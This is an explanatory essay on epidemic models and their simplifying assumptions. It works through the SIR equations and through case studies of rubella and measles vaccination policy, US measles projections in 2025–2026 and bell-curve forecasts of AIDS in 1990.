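# Epidemiological models with strong simplifying assumptions: when they are rejected and when they remain useful

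## How an epidemic model works and what it takes for granted

An epidemic model is a set of mathematical rules for working out how an infection spreads through a population. Health officials use such models to estimate how many people will fall ill and when, and to compare the effects of a vaccine, a school closure or no action. The rules are always much simpler than reality. A typical model assumes that any two people have the same chance of meeting and that everyone keeps the same habits throughout an epidemic lasting months, although nobody believes either assumption. Critics have rejected models on those grounds, and modellers have replied that the simplifications don't affect the result they need. Each side has sometimes been right. These disputes are easier to follow after looking at one model in detail, and nearly everyone starts with the SIR model, whose letters stand for susceptible,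 infectious and recovered.

### From mosquitoes to epidemics

In 1760 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli calculated that inoculation with smallpox would lengthen the average life by more than three years, even though it killed some of the people who received it (Heesterbeek and Roberts, *How mathematical epidemiology became a field of biology*, 2015). Modern epidemic modelling began with Ronald Ross, a British doctor who showed in 1897 that mosquitoes transmit malaria and then wanted to know how many mosquitoes a town had to get rid of.

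Smith, Battle and colleagues (2012), in *Ross, Macdonald, and a Theory for the Dynamics and Control*, quote Ross's reasoning from 1902. Halving the number of mosquitoes would halve the bites, so half as many people would catch malaria. But mosquitoes pick up the parasite from people, so a smaller share of the remaining mosquitoes would carry it, and Ross supposed that infections might fall to a quarter of their old level. By 1908 he had turned this into a mathematical model with a critical density of mosquitoes per person. Malaria persisted above that density and died out below it, even if some mosquitoes remained. Until then, according to Brauer (2017) in *Mathematical epidemiology*, people generally believed that malaria would last as long as the mosquitoes did.

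Ross had worked with Anderson McKendrick, a young doctor with an even greater talent for mathematics, on a 1901 mission to Sierra Leone. In 1927 McKendrick and his Edinburgh colleague William Kermack published *A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics*, the basis for most later epidemic modelling. They wanted to know why epidemics stop. People usually said that either the disease had run out of people to infect or the germ had grown weaker. Kermack and McKendrick showed that an epidemic can end without either of these happening.

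### The three equations

The simplest case in their paper is what textbooks now call the SIR model. In modern notation:

dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dR/dt = γI

S, I and R are the shares of the population who are susceptible (able to catch the disease), infectious, and recovered. R also includes the dead because, like the recovered, they can no longer catch or spread the disease. Time t is measured in days, and dS/dt is the rate at which S changes. The transmission rate β (beta) is the number of people one infectious person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible. The recovery rate γ (gamma) is the rate at which infectious people stop being infectious, so the average infectious period is 1/γ days.

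The product βSI in the first equation is the share of the population newly infected each day. Each infectious person makes β contacts a day that can pass on the disease, and a fraction S of those contacts are with people who can still catch it. Using S for this fraction assumes homogeneous mixing, meaning that any two people are equally likely to meet and infect one another. The physician W. H. Hamer proposed this rule for new infections in 1906, and it has the same form as the law chemists use for molecules colliding at random in a solution. The second equation adds the new infections to the infectious group and subtracts the recoveries, and the third adds those recoveries to R.

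Suppose β is 0.5 and γ is 0.2. An infectious person then infects somebody every two days and stays infectious for five days on average, and so causes 2.5 infections. This number, β/γ, is the basic reproduction number R0, the average number of people one case infects when everyone is susceptible. The R in R0 has nothing to do with the recovered group. Neither Ross nor Kermack and McKendrick named the quantity, and it became well defined mainly through George Macdonald's work on malaria in the 1950s.

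As the epidemic goes on, a growing share of contacts are with people who are already immune. The effective reproduction number, Re, is the average number of people each case infects at a given moment, and in this model it equals R0 times S. In the second equation, the infectious group grows as long as βS is larger than γ, that is, as long as Re is above 1, or equivalently S is above 1/R0. With an R0 of 2.5, growth stops when S has fallen to 40%, so that 60% of the population are immune. This is the herd immunity threshold, 1 − 1/R0. Above it, infections decline without any other measures, whether the immunity comes from vaccination or infection.

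Infections continue after an epidemic reaches the herd immunity threshold, though people often assume they stop there. The share of the population that is infectious peaks at the threshold, and *Epidemic interventions* (Gog and Hollingsworth, 2021) gives its size as 1 − (1 + ln R0)/R0, where ln is the natural logarithm. For an R0 of 2.5, that is 23% of the population. Each of these people will infect fewer than one other on average, but there are so many of them that they will still cause many new infections.

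To find where the epidemic does end, divide the first equation by the third. Time drops out, leaving dS/dR = −R0 S. If nearly everyone was susceptible at the start, the solution is S = exp(−R0 R), where exp is the exponential function. At the end nobody is infectious, so everyone is either still susceptible or recovered. Write z for the share of people who caught the disease at some point. Then R is z, S is 1 − z, and the result is the final-size equation:

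z = 1 − exp(−R0 z)

*Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures* derives the same result without calculus. If a share z of the population catches the disease and each case makes R0 transmissions, the average person receives R0 z transmissions. In a large, well-mixed population these are spread at random, so the chance that a given person receives none, and therefore escapes infection, is exp(−R0 z).

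The unknown z appears on both sides of the equation, so the easiest way to solve it is to start with a guess and refine it repeatedly. With R0 at 2.5, putting z = 1 into the right side gives 0.918. Putting in 0.918 gives 0.899, the next round gives 0.894, and the values settle at 0.893. About 89% of the population catches the disease if nothing changes, 29 percentage points more than the herd immunity threshold. The remaining 11% never catch it, so the answer to Kermack and McKendrick's question is that the epidemic ends while some people are still susceptible.

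Kermack and McKendrick's own version used population density. It predicts that a small epidemic will infect about twice as many people as the excess over the threshold. If a disease needs 1,000 susceptible people per square kilometre to spread and a district has 1,050, the epidemic will infect about 100 people per square kilometre. That leaves about 950 susceptible, as far below the threshold as the district started above it.

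### What the model takes for granted

All of this arithmetic depends on at least six assumptions, and for any real disease several of them are false.

| Assumption | What it means | What relaxing it tends to do |
|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous mixing | Any two people are equally likely to meet and infect one another | Lowers the herd immunity threshold for a given R0, because people with many contacts catch the disease early; clusters of unvaccinated people push the other way |
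| Constant behaviour | β stays the same however many people are dying | Lowers the peak and the total, and can produce new waves when people relax |
| Exponentially distributed infectious periods | Someone on day ten is as likely to recover tomorrow as someone on day one | Leaves the final size alone, but changes the timing and the R0 that modellers infer from early growth |
| Equal susceptibility | The same exposure carries the same risk for everyone | Lowers the threshold and the total, because the most susceptible people catch the disease first |
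| Lasting immunity | Nobody catches the disease twice | Lets the disease persist or come back |
| Closed population | No births and no arrivals | Brings in new susceptible people, so that the disease can settle in for good |

Kermack and McKendrick dropped the last assumption themselves in a second paper, *Contributions to the mathematical theory of epidemics* (1932), which added births and immigration. The final-size equation depends heavily on constant behaviour. *Final Size for Epidemic Models with Asymptomatic Transmission* explains that the derivation works only if an infectious person is as dangerous to a given susceptible person late in the epidemic as at the start. Once people avoid each other out of fear, this condition fails and the 89% no longer follows.

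The exponential infectious period is the oddest assumption in the table, since no disease works that way. *Revisiting the standard for modeling the spread of infectious diseases* criticizes the constant recovery rate as a choice of mathematical convenience. That criticism is fair to the textbook model but a little unfair to the 1927 paper, whose general equations let infectiousness and recovery vary with the time since infection. Diekmann, Inaba and Thieme (2025), in *Mathematical epidemiology of infectious diseases*, are openly annoyed that people cite the 1927 paper only for the SIR model. They also show that the final-size equation holds for the general version, so the total number infected depends only on R0, however a person's infectiousness rises and falls during the illness.

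The false assumption therefore does not affect the prediction of how many people will catch the disease for a given R0. But it matters a great deal when estimating R0 itself, which modellers usually do early in an outbreak from the speed at which cases grow. Suppose cases grow at a rate of 0.3 per day, doubling every 2.3 days, and the average time between catching the disease and passing it on is five days. Under the SIR model, R0 is 1 + 0.3 × 5, or 2.5. If every case instead passed the disease on exactly five days after catching it, the general equation that Diekmann and colleagues give for this conversion would make R0 equal to exp(0.3 × 5), or about 4.5. The same case counts would then imply a herd immunity threshold of 78% instead of 60%. Real diseases lie somewhere between these extremes.

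The assumption of homogeneous mixing can cause similar errors that are hard to notice. In *John Cross, epidemic theory, and mathematically modeling the Norwich smallpox epidemic*, Olson and Reluga (2024) re-examined an epidemic that killed 530 people in the English city of Norwich in 1819. John Cross, a local surgeon, had recorded the deaths month by month and estimated that one in six cases was fatal. From his notes on the families he treated, Olson and Reluga inferred that about 13,300 of the city's 40,000 people were susceptible. With those figures, the SIR model fit the death curve fairly well, but only with an infectious period of about three days, which is far too short for smallpox.

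Olson and Reluga then let the number of susceptible people vary to improve the fit. The error halved and the infectious period rose to a plausible 21 days, but R0 came out at 23. Letting the death rate vary instead gave exactly the same death curve, with an R0 of 6.5 and 11,142 infections rather than 3,198. Death records alone cannot distinguish these two versions, because only the product of the number of susceptible people and the death rate affects the number of deaths. Statisticians say the two quantities are not separately identifiable. Finally, Olson and Reluga dropped homogeneous mixing and used a network model, in which the number of contacts varies from person to person. It fitted about as well as the best SIR versions while keeping Cross's figures, with an infectious period of 15 days. The network model does have an extra parameter to adjust, and twelve monthly totals are little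 data. Still, the mixing assumption seems to have had little effect on the fit to the death curve while badly distorting the estimates of the disease's characteristics.

A model can fit the data closely even when it leaves out a cause of the epidemic's decline. Kermack and McKendrick compared their theory with weekly plague deaths in Bombay in 1905–06, and the calculated curve ran close to the recorded one. They listed five assumptions they had made about the rats that carried the plague, wrote that "none of these assumptions are strictly fulfilled", and warned readers against deducing the actual rates from the fit. They did not mention that plague in Bombay was seasonal. Olson and Reluga, drawing on Nicolas Bacaër, report that it had returned with the seasons since at least 1897 and continued to do so beyond 1911, and that people mostly caught it from rats through fleas. The epidemic of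 1906 probably faded at least partly because the season ended, whereas in the model it faded because susceptible people ran out.

### Other kinds of model

Compartmental models sort a population into states and give the rates of movement between them. The SIR model is the smallest, and modellers extend it by adding compartments or changing how people move between them. An SEIR model adds an exposed stage for people who have caught the disease but can't yet pass it on, and an SIRS model returns recovered people to the susceptible group when their immunity wears off. Splitting every compartment by age accounts for children mostly meeting other children. Brauer separates simple "strategic" models, which show general behaviour, from detailed "tactical" models for specific decisions, and says that choosing which age group to target requires a detailed model. The method used to calculate a model's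 results can also introduce a false assumption. *Compartmental Epidemiological Models* (2026) describes how a common shortcut for moving the SIR model forward one day at a time can, when transmission is high, infect more people than exist and leave a negative number of susceptible people.

An individual-based simulation replaces compartments with artificial people, places them in households, schools and workplaces, and simulates who infects whom. This removes the assumption of homogeneous mixing, but it requires many more inputs and a long program that outsiders find hard to check. Gog and Hollingsworth suggest using the SIR model as a benchmark for such simulations. They tried this on a simulation that a team at Imperial College London gave to British government advisers in February 2020. In that simulation, closing schools and universities cut total infections by 11%, 8% and 6% for R0 values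 of 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4 respectively. The SIR model gives reductions of that size if the closures cut transmission by around 10–15%. The figures for the epidemic's peak did not match quite as well, which Gog and Hollingsworth suggest may be because the closures ended after 13 weeks in the Imperial simulation but never ended in their model.

A branching process is a model in which each case infects a random number of others, generation by generation. It suits the first days of an outbreak, when there are few cases and chance matters. In the SIR equations, a disease with an R0 above 1 always takes off, but in a branching process it may die out by chance, with a probability that depends on how unevenly people infect others. With an R0 of 2.5, an outbreak that starts from one case dies out about 11% of the time if the number of people each case infects varies only as much as pure chance would produce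 (a Poisson distribution). If infectious periods vary as they do in the SIR model, the figure is 40%.

In curve fitting, the forecaster chooses a shape, such as a bell curve, adjusts it to past counts, and reads the future off the rest of the curve, without representing how infection spreads. A century ago, Ross distinguished this approach from his own, in which "we assume a knowledge of the causes", derive the consequences and compare them with the statistics. The alternative was to begin with the statistics, fit laws to them and work backwards. On the Norwich deaths, a bell curve did almost as well as the SIR model with Cross's figures, with a typical error of 5.5 deaths against 5.2. But the bell curve is symmetrical, and the real epidemic rose faster than it fell. A bell curve also doesn't represent contacts between people, so it can't be used to estimate the effect of closing schools.

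Regression on health data often doesn't model contagion. Statisticians compare people, places or years to estimate how an outcome varies with an exposure or policy, such as cancer with radiation dose or deaths with lockdowns. They make strong assumptions about the shape of the relationship, which may be a straight line for simplicity, and they assume that no other differences explain the result.

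### Forecasts and scenario projections

Any of these models can produce a forecast or a scenario projection. A forecast is a statement of what its author expects to happen, for example that hospitals will admit between 2,000 and 3,000 patients next week. Anyone can check it against actual admissions once the week is over. A scenario projection is a statement of what would happen if stated conditions held. The 89% above is a scenario projection that assumes an R0 of 2.5 and no change in behaviour throughout the epidemic.

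The same model gives very different numbers under different conditions. If people halve transmission for the whole epidemic, Gog and Hollingsworth's formulas give a total of 37% of the population infected, with about 2% infected at the peak. If people cut transmission by 60% or more, Re starts at or below 1 and there is no epidemic.

Suppose a government publishes the 89% figure, people stay at home, and 5% of the population catches the disease. The figure would have been badly wrong as a forecast, but it may have been sound as a projection, because it was conditional on people carrying on as normal. They didn't, perhaps partly because they had seen the number. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, what would have happened if they had carried on as normal.

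This defence is legitimate but also convenient, since a modeller can blame any miss on changed behaviour. It can be checked in several ways. The projection should match the early weeks, before anyone reacted. Later studies can test the inputs, such as the death rate. Some towns or countries may have come close to meeting the stated conditions, and their outcomes can be compared with the projection. One can also ask whether the condition was worth modelling. Assuming that nothing changes for a year is useful for showing why something has to change, but much less useful for deciding how many hospital beds to build. When officials or journalists present a projection as what is going to happen, it seems fair to judge that claim as a forecast.

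Every epidemic model contains false assumptions, so pointing one out is easy and settles very little. Some philosophers and modellers judge a model by its adequacy for purpose, meaning whether it can answer a particular question, even if the model is not true. For a disputed model, this means asking whether the false assumption affects the answer to that question.

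## Measles and rubella vaccination: a crude model that warned correctly

Around 1980, modellers warned that vaccinating some children against rubella could harm more babies than vaccinating none. Rubella, or German measles, is usually a mild illness with a rash. But if a woman catches it early in pregnancy, the fetus may die or the baby may have congenital rubella syndrome (CRS), which can include deafness, cataracts and heart defects. Anderson and Grenfell (1986), in *Quantitative investigations of different vaccination policies*, put the risk of CRS at about 80% for babies whose mothers caught rubella in the first three months of pregnancy. The number of women who catch rubella while pregnant is therefore what matters for policy, and it can rise while total cases fall.

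### Fewer infections, but later ones

Vaccinating some babies also helps the others, because less virus circulates and unvaccinated children are exposed to it later. For most childhood diseases this delay is harmless or beneficial, but with rubella it can move a girl's infection from age 6 to age 20, when she may be pregnant.

The SIR model shows this once it includes births and deaths. Suppose people live L years on average, so that each year a share 1/L of the population dies and is replaced by newborns, and doctors vaccinate a share p of the newborns. In the long run, the disease settles at a level where each case infects one other person on average. Since each case infects R0 × S others, where S is the susceptible share of the population, S must equal 1/R0. Vaccination doesn't change that share, but it raises the average age of susceptible people.

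Newly susceptible babies arrive at a rate of (1 − p)/L a year. Susceptible people leave the group by catching the disease, at an annual rate λ (lambda), or by dying, at a rate 1/L. In the steady state the arrivals equal the departures:

(1 − p)/L = (λ + 1/L)/R0

Rearranging gives λ = (R0(1 − p) − 1)/L.

With a life expectancy of 70 and an R0 of 12, the infection rate λ without vaccination is 11/70, or about 16% a year, and the average wait for infection is 6.4 years. The chance of catching rubella between 15 and 40 is exp(−15λ) − exp(−40λ), which is 9%. If doctors vaccinate half of all newborns, λ falls to 5/70 and the average wait rises to 14 years. Then 28.5% of the unvaccinated, or 14% of the whole population, catch rubella between 15 and 40. Total infections fall by 55%, but infections at childbearing ages rise by half.

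With an R0 of 6 the same programme does good. The share infected between 15 and 40 falls from 29% to 17%.

| R0 | Infected at ages 15–40, no vaccination | Infected at ages 15–40, half of newborns vaccinated | Coverage above which vaccination beats doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 29% | 17% | Any |
| 8 | 20% | 17% | About 35% |
| 12 | 9% | 14% | About 73% |
| 16 | 4% | 10% | About 86% |

A very infectious disease reaches nearly every girl before she is 15, so delaying infection can only increase cases among women. With an R0 of 6, many women catch rubella as adults even without vaccination, and the vaccine prevents more of those infections than the delay adds. The thresholds in the table are rough because the calculation leaves out deaths before 40 and counts an infection at 16 or 39 the same as one at 27, when births are far more common.

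The epidemiologist E. G. Knox described the effect in 1980. He found that rubella and CRS both decline for some years after the vaccine is introduced and that CRS rises above its old level only later, so an early decline is not evidence that coverage is high enough. *Vaccination against rubella and measles* (Anderson and May, 1983) also used fairly simple equations. Its critical coverage for England was 55%, according to *Modelling to inform rubella vaccine introduction*, a presentation by Ferrari, Vynnycky and Winter.

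### Britain, the United States and the mixing assumption

Britain and the United States had by then chosen opposite policies. American doctors vaccinated boys and girls at around 15 months, school entry laws required proof of vaccination, and coverage passed 90%. Britain vaccinated only girls, between the ages of 10 and 15, and deliberately let the virus circulate among younger children so that most girls would catch it before they reached vaccination age. Tookey and Peckham (1999) report that before Britain began this policy in 1970, 200 to 300 babies a year were born in England and Wales with defects from rubella.

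The British policy can't backfire, since vaccinating 12-year-olds hardly affects how the virus spreads among small children. But it can never bring CRS down to zero, because about 15% of girls reached 15 without the vaccine, and some of them were later exposed to the virus while pregnant. By the mid-1980s the decline in British cases was slowing, and the obvious proposal was to vaccinate toddlers as well.

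The models that had identified the danger assumed that a susceptible person has the same yearly risk of infection at every age. This was known to be unrealistic, because children catch most of their infections from other children. Anderson and Grenfell replaced the assumption with transmission rates between six age groups, estimated from case reports and more than 3,000 blood samples. They tried three patterns of contact: intense mixing among children, mixing mainly within each age group, and close contact between small children and adults their parents' age.

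Their main conclusion was that vaccinating toddlers would improve on the British policy only if coverage of both boys and girls went above about 60%. Earlier work that assumed uniform risk had given the same figure. British uptake of the measles vaccine was close to this threshold at the time, at around 60%. They recommended vaccinating toddlers at high coverage while continuing to vaccinate teenage girls and adult women. In 1988 Britain began offering the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine (MMR) to all one-year-olds.

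The false assumption of homogeneous mixing therefore had little effect on the predicted age shift. That result is robust because it needs only the much weaker assumption that vaccinated children pass on less virus, so the rest encounter it later. It also agreed with the data available at the time, which showed that American cases had shifted towards older ages in the early years of mass vaccination, before coverage was high. *Age-related changes in the rate of disease transmission*, a 1985 paper, called the agreement between such models and observation "surprisingly good" given how simple they were.

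### Greece in 1993

Greece then did roughly what the modellers had advised against, without planning to. *Increase in congenital rubella occurrence after immunisation in Greece* (Panagiotopoulos, Antoniadou and Valassi-Adam, 1999) reconstructs the history from scattered surveys. MMR went on sale around 1975 and private paediatricians gave it to one-year-olds, but the health ministry classed rubella vaccination as optional and nobody set out to reach high coverage. A programme for teenage girls, begun in 1980, was limited. Coverage stayed below 50% throughout the 1980s.

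Among pregnant women tested in Athens, the share susceptible to rubella was 12% in 1971–75 and 11% in 1980, then rose to 24% in 1984–89 and 36% in 1990–91. A large rubella epidemic followed in 1993. The average age of patients at health services in and around Athens was 17, compared with about 8.5 in the early 1960s, and 64% were 15 or older. Doctors reported fewer cases than in the large epidemic of 1983, but the rate among people over 15 was higher. Babies with congenital rubella syndrome (CRS) were born six or seven months later. Laboratories confirmed 25 cases, or 24.6 per 100,000 live births, and at least seven of those babies died. This was probably the largest CRS epidemic in Greece since 1950.

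One of the two main reasons for doubt is that Greece had no system for counting CRS. Investigators searched hospital admissions after the 1993 epidemic more carefully than anyone had before, so part of the rise may come from the search. Panagiotopoulos and colleagues accept that earlier cases were missing from the record, but think an epidemic of this size is unlikely to have gone unmentioned in journals or official files. A ministry inquiry after the 1983 epidemic had reported no problems among pregnant women. The researchers' evidence on patients' ages is stronger, since it doesn't depend on counting babies and every health service they studied showed the same shift.

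The other doubt is whether the vaccine caused the whole shift. A woman of 27 who was pregnant in 1990 had been 12 when the vaccine went on sale. If children caught rubella at 8.5 on average, about a quarter of her classmates would still have been susceptible then. Even if rubella had vanished from Greece at that point, the susceptible share could not have risen to 36% by 1990. Either the Athens samples were unusual or something besides the vaccine was already reducing children's exposure.

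Falling birth rates may explain part of the rise in susceptible women. When families have fewer children, there are fewer small children to spread the virus, so people catch it later even without a vaccine. In projections for countries without the vaccine, Ferrari and colleagues find that each 10% fall in the birth rate raises the rate of CRS by around 10%. Greek births fell steeply in the 1980s, which would have added to the number of susceptible women, but the effect seems too weak to have tripled it alone. The model fits the teenagers and youngest mothers of 1993 much better than older mothers, because they were small children when vaccination began. The vaccine probably caused most of the harm, with other factors contributing.

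King (1999) concluded in *Vaccination policies*, an editorial printed with the Greek paper, that health authorities "can't afford to be half hearted" about vaccination. A smaller outbreak in 1999, again mostly among young adults, led to four more babies with CRS.

### When the warning became a rule

The World Health Organization (WHO) turned the result into policy. From 2000 its guidance set a minimum coverage of 80%, and from 2011 it advised countries to introduce rubella vaccine only once they had reached that level with measles vaccine, which children usually get in the same injection. This precaution made sense if R0 was high. Most estimates of R0 came from Europe, and the assumptions for poor countries rested largely on two studies, which estimated it at 16 in The Gambia and 11 in Ethiopia.

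According to the Vaccine Impact Modelling Consortium (VIMC, 2024), the 80% rule assumed an R0 above 8, but later estimates were much lower in the countries still without the vaccine. In the table above, the lower R0 moves a country from the rows where partial coverage does harm to the rows where it helps. The mechanism in the model was right, but the advice drawn from it depended on R0, which few people had measured in those countries.

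In *Estimated Current and Future Congenital Rubella Syndrome Incidence*, Lebo, Vynnycky and colleagues (2025) estimate that the 19 countries with no rubella vaccination programme at the end of 2023 accounted for 24,000 of the world's 32,000 CRS cases in 2019. Ten of the 19 still fell short of the 80% mark. Without the vaccine, the model projects about 1.03 million cases in the 19 countries from 2025 to 2055. With a campaign for everyone up to the age of 14, then routine vaccination and repeat campaigns, it projects fewer than 60,000, even if the campaigns reach only 60% of children.

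A second team ran the same scenarios on a model that, unlike the first, included seasons and changing birth rates, and found similar percentage reductions. In September 2024 WHO's advisers dropped the 80% rule. Both models assumed routine coverage would stay at its 2018–19 level for 30 years, which is optimistic for countries where it fell by up to a third during the pandemic. Still, if the newer R0 estimates are right, the old rule kept the vaccine from places where it would have prevented thousands of cases a year.

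### England's measles epidemic that never came

Measles raises the same problem of delayed effects, though the main concern is not infection in pregnancy. In 1994 the British government offered a combined measles and rubella vaccine to every child aged 5 to 16 "to help avert a predicted measles epidemic", as Tookey and Peckham put it. The prediction came from models that combined blood surveys of immunity at each age with rates of contact between age groups. The models indicated that too many schoolchildren had neither been vaccinated nor had measles, and that the disease would return mainly in schools.

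Low case numbers at the time would have been poor evidence for the critics' claim that no epidemic was coming. Each measles case infects about 16 others in a fully susceptible population, so an epidemic needs a little over 6% of people to be susceptible. If births each year equal one seventieth of the population and 15% of those babies stay susceptible, the susceptible share grows by about 0.2 percentage points a year while the virus is absent. A country that starts with 3% susceptible could then go 15 years with hardly any measles before a large outbreak became possible.

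The absence of an epidemic can't settle the argument, because the critics had predicted it and the modellers would also have expected it once the campaign had reached the schools. *Sero-prevalence of measles and rubella immunoglobulin G serum antibody*, a study of immunity in England in 2018, credits the campaign and high MMR uptake with interrupting the transmission of both diseases. The modellers have the better case, because their claim rested on measured immunity, which anyone could check without waiting for an epidemic. But measuring who is susceptible is more useful for showing that an epidemic is possible than for predicting when it will arrive.

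A second British prediction shows how uncertain the timing is. In a note printed with the Greek study, the *BMJ*'s science editor, Abi Berger, reported that MMR uptake had dropped by 5% after scares about the vaccine's safety, so a new measles epidemic was expected within two years. No epidemic had come by 2001, and measles became established in England again only later in the decade.

### Measles in the United States, 2025 and 2026

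*Modeling Reemergence of Vaccine-Eliminated Infectious Diseases Under Declining Vaccination in the US* (Kiang, Bubar and colleagues, April 2025) is the most prominent recent projection of this kind. It simulated measles, rubella, polio and diphtheria in the 50 states and the District of Columbia over 25 years. The model gave each state its own population, level of immunity and risk of travellers bringing in infection, and based current vaccination rates on data from 2004 to 2023.

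| Childhood vaccination | Projected US measles cases over 25 years | 95% uncertainty interval |
|---|---|---|
| MMR 5% higher | 5,800 | 3,100 to 19,400 |
| Current rates | 851,300 | 381,300 to 1.3 million |
| MMR 10% lower | 11.1 million | 10.1 to 12.1 million |
| All routine vaccines 50% lower | 51.2 million | 49.7 to 52.5 million |

At current vaccination rates, measles became endemic again in 83% of simulations, after 20.9 years on average. Endemic here means that each case infects at least one other person, on average, for 12 months (Scientific American, *See the Dramatic Consequences of Vaccination Rates Teetering on a 'Knife's Edge'*). A 5% rise in vaccination cuts total cases by a factor of almost 150. Such sensitivity is typical of a disease close to its herd immunity threshold, and it means that a small error in coverage or immunity could change the projected number of cases enormously.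 The uncertainty intervals are narrow by comparison because each assumes that its scenario's vaccination rates are right.

Rubella also returns in the 50% scenario. It becomes endemic after about 18 years, with 9.9 million cases and 10,700 babies with CRS over the whole period.

According to the trade journal AJMC (2025), the model left out emergency vaccination during outbreaks, changes in people's behaviour, and any tendency of unvaccinated people to mix with each other. It also left out spread across state lines (Stanford Medicine, 2025). Emergency vaccination and cautious parents would reduce the number of cases, while clusters of unvaccinated families and infected travellers from other states would help the virus establish itself sooner. William Schaffner, a professor of preventive medicine at Vanderbilt University, called the result a "well-thought-out worst-case scenario" in ABC7's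 *Even a small uptick in vaccination could prevent millions of US measles cases*. He wasn't sure it would happen, since overall vaccination remained high despite pockets of unvaccinated children.

On one measure, events overtook the study's worst case within 19 months. When the study came out, the US outbreak had reached 800 cases, according to CIDRAP's *'On the precipice of disaster'*. Canada and Mexico had more cases in 2025, with 5,436 and 6,428 respectively, according to the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO, 2026). In November 2025 PAHO announced that the Americas had lost their measles-free status. The United States, which had held its own status since 2000, lost it on 17 November 2026, along with Mexico and Bolivia. By then it had recorded 5,412 cases that year, with more than 590 people in hospital, according to Inquisitr's *PAHO strips US, Mexico and Bolivia of measles elimination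 status* (2026). States had reported 10 deaths, and MMR coverage among kindergarten children had fallen to 92.4%, according to Contagion Live's *Reports Say US Loses Measles Elimination Status After 26 Years* (2026).

That doesn't make the projection a clear failure as a forecast. PAHO withdraws elimination status when the virus has circulated without a break for more than 12 months, which can happen even with few cases at a time. The model's 851,300 cases average 34,000 a year, about six times the 2026 count, so measles is still far rarer than the model projects it will become. Vaccination coverage has also slipped since 2023, when the data behind the "current" scenario end. But the projected average of 21 years before measles circulated continuously again was much too long.

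The mixing assumption is a likely reason. Suppose 92.4% of children in a state are vaccinated, the vaccine always works, and measles has an R0 of 16. If everyone mixes evenly, each case infects 1.2 others, and outbreaks grow slowly. Suppose instead that 5% of the children live in communities where only half are vaccinated, and that those children meet only each other. Each case there infects eight others, while coverage among the remaining children is 94.6% and each case infects fewer than one. The state's average coverage is the same, but measles now spreads quickly in a few communities and can keep going as long as it reaches new ones.

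Assumptions about mixing barely mattered for the rubella question, because vaccination delayed infection under every contact pattern that Anderson and Grenfell tried, but they may matter more than any others in the model for predicting when measles returns. Kumar and Lo (2026), in *Re-emergence of vaccine-preventable diseases in the post-elimination era*, argue for concentrating on the places at greatest risk. Lo was also the senior author of the 2025 projections.

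## Fitting a bell curve: AIDS in 1990 and COVID-19 in 2020

The measles and rubella models were crude, but they all represented people infecting one another, which curve fitting does not. Researchers fitted bell curves to AIDS in 1990 and to COVID-19 in 2020, and both times they predicted that the epidemic would fade much sooner than it did.

### Farr's law

The idea goes back to William Farr, who compiled health statistics for the government of England and Wales. He set out a "law of epidemics" in an official report of 1840, according to *A model for the spread of infectious diseases compatible with case data*. Farr's law holds that epidemics rise and fall roughly symmetrically. In 1866 Farr used similar reasoning to predict the end of an outbreak of rinderpest, a cattle disease. Cases were still rising, but by a smaller factor in each four-week period. Olson and Reluga think this was probably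 the first mathematical forecast of an epidemic. In the early 20th century John Brownlee turned the idea into a formula by fitting the normal distribution, or bell curve, to case counts.

Suppose a disease kills 10 people on day 0, 40 on day 5 and 130 on day 10. Daily deaths grew by a factor of 4 and then 3.25, and the ratio of those factors is 3.25/4, or 0.81. If deaths follow a normal curve, this "second ratio" stays constant, so the next factors are 2.64, 2.15, 1.74 and so on. Deaths start to fall once the factor drops below 1. The three counts therefore determine the whole curve, which peaks at about 2,100 deaths a day around day 36.

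The trouble is how much the answer depends on the last count:

| Deaths on day 10 | Deaths per day at the peak | Day of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 590 | 27 |
| 130 | 2,100 | 36 |
| 140 | 27,000 | 54 |

Chance alone typically moves a count of 130 by about 11 in either direction. Real forecasters use more than three counts, which helps, but before the peak they must still measure a slight slowing of growth in noisy data. Late reports can look like a slowdown or hide one. After the peak, its height and date are in the data, but by then the forecast is less useful. The fall is also an assumption until it happens, and as with smallpox in Norwich, it may be slower than the rise.

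### AIDS in the United States

In March 1990 Dennis Bregman and Alexander Langmuir of the University of Southern California applied Farr's law to American AIDS cases in the medical journal *JAMA*. A normal curve closely fitted their data for 1982 to 1987, when yearly cases rose from 920 to 19,333. The curve peaked in late 1988 and fell to almost nothing. The Globe and Mail's *Experts challenge U.S. report on AIDS forecasting decline* (1990) lists the curve's yearly projections: 21,978 new cases in 1988, 21,604 in 1989, 18,363 in 1990 and 921 in 1995, with a total of about 200,000.

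All of these yearly figures follow from the second ratio, which Nishiura (2007), in *Lessons from previous predictions of HIV/AIDS in the United States and Japan*, gives as 0.8647. Applying it year after year reproduces the projection for 1995 to within about one case. The yearly figures add up to only about 142,000, including the cases before 1988. The total of 200,000 presumably allows for cases that doctors never reported, or for the low level of continuing cases that Bregman and Langmuir expected.

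*JAMA* printed the paper with two critical editorials, whose writers included researchers at the National Cancer Institute and the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC). The journal's editor, George Lundberg, said this was unusual, but that three "world-class" reviewers had urged him to publish the paper and that there was at least a possibility it was right.

The critics had a strong argument against the forecast without waiting for later case counts. CDC's *Estimates of HIV Prevalence and Projected AIDS Cases*, published a month earlier, estimated that about one million Americans had HIV, of whom no more than 10% had been diagnosed with AIDS. The virus usually takes years to cause AIDS, so most future cases would come from people who already carried it. A total of 200,000 would be right only if some 800,000 infected people never developed the disease and nobody else caught the virus. Blood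 surveys had shown how many people were infected, but a curve fitted to AIDS cases did not use that information.

CDC's experts based their own projections partly on back-calculation. In this method, statisticians use the number of AIDS cases seen so far and the usual delay between infection and illness to estimate how many people caught HIV in each earlier year. They then project future cases from the number of infected people who are not yet ill. The experts expected 52,000 to 57,000 diagnoses in 1990 and 61,000 to 98,000 in 1993. Surveillance eventually recorded about 49,000 diagnoses for 1990. If doctors reported 85% of cases, as CDC assumed, the true figure was about 58,000, just above the projected range.

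The table compares the bell curve with the cases health departments reported, taken from CDC's *First 500,000 AIDS Cases* (1995) and *HIV/AIDS Surveillance Report*. The projections for 1988–1992 and for 1992 alone are calculated from the second ratio.

| Period | Bell-curve projection | Cases reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1988–1992 | about 84,000 | 203,217 |
| 1992 | about 8,600 | 47,453 |
| 1995 | 921 | 74,180 |
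| Total by the end of 1995 | about 200,000 | 513,486 |

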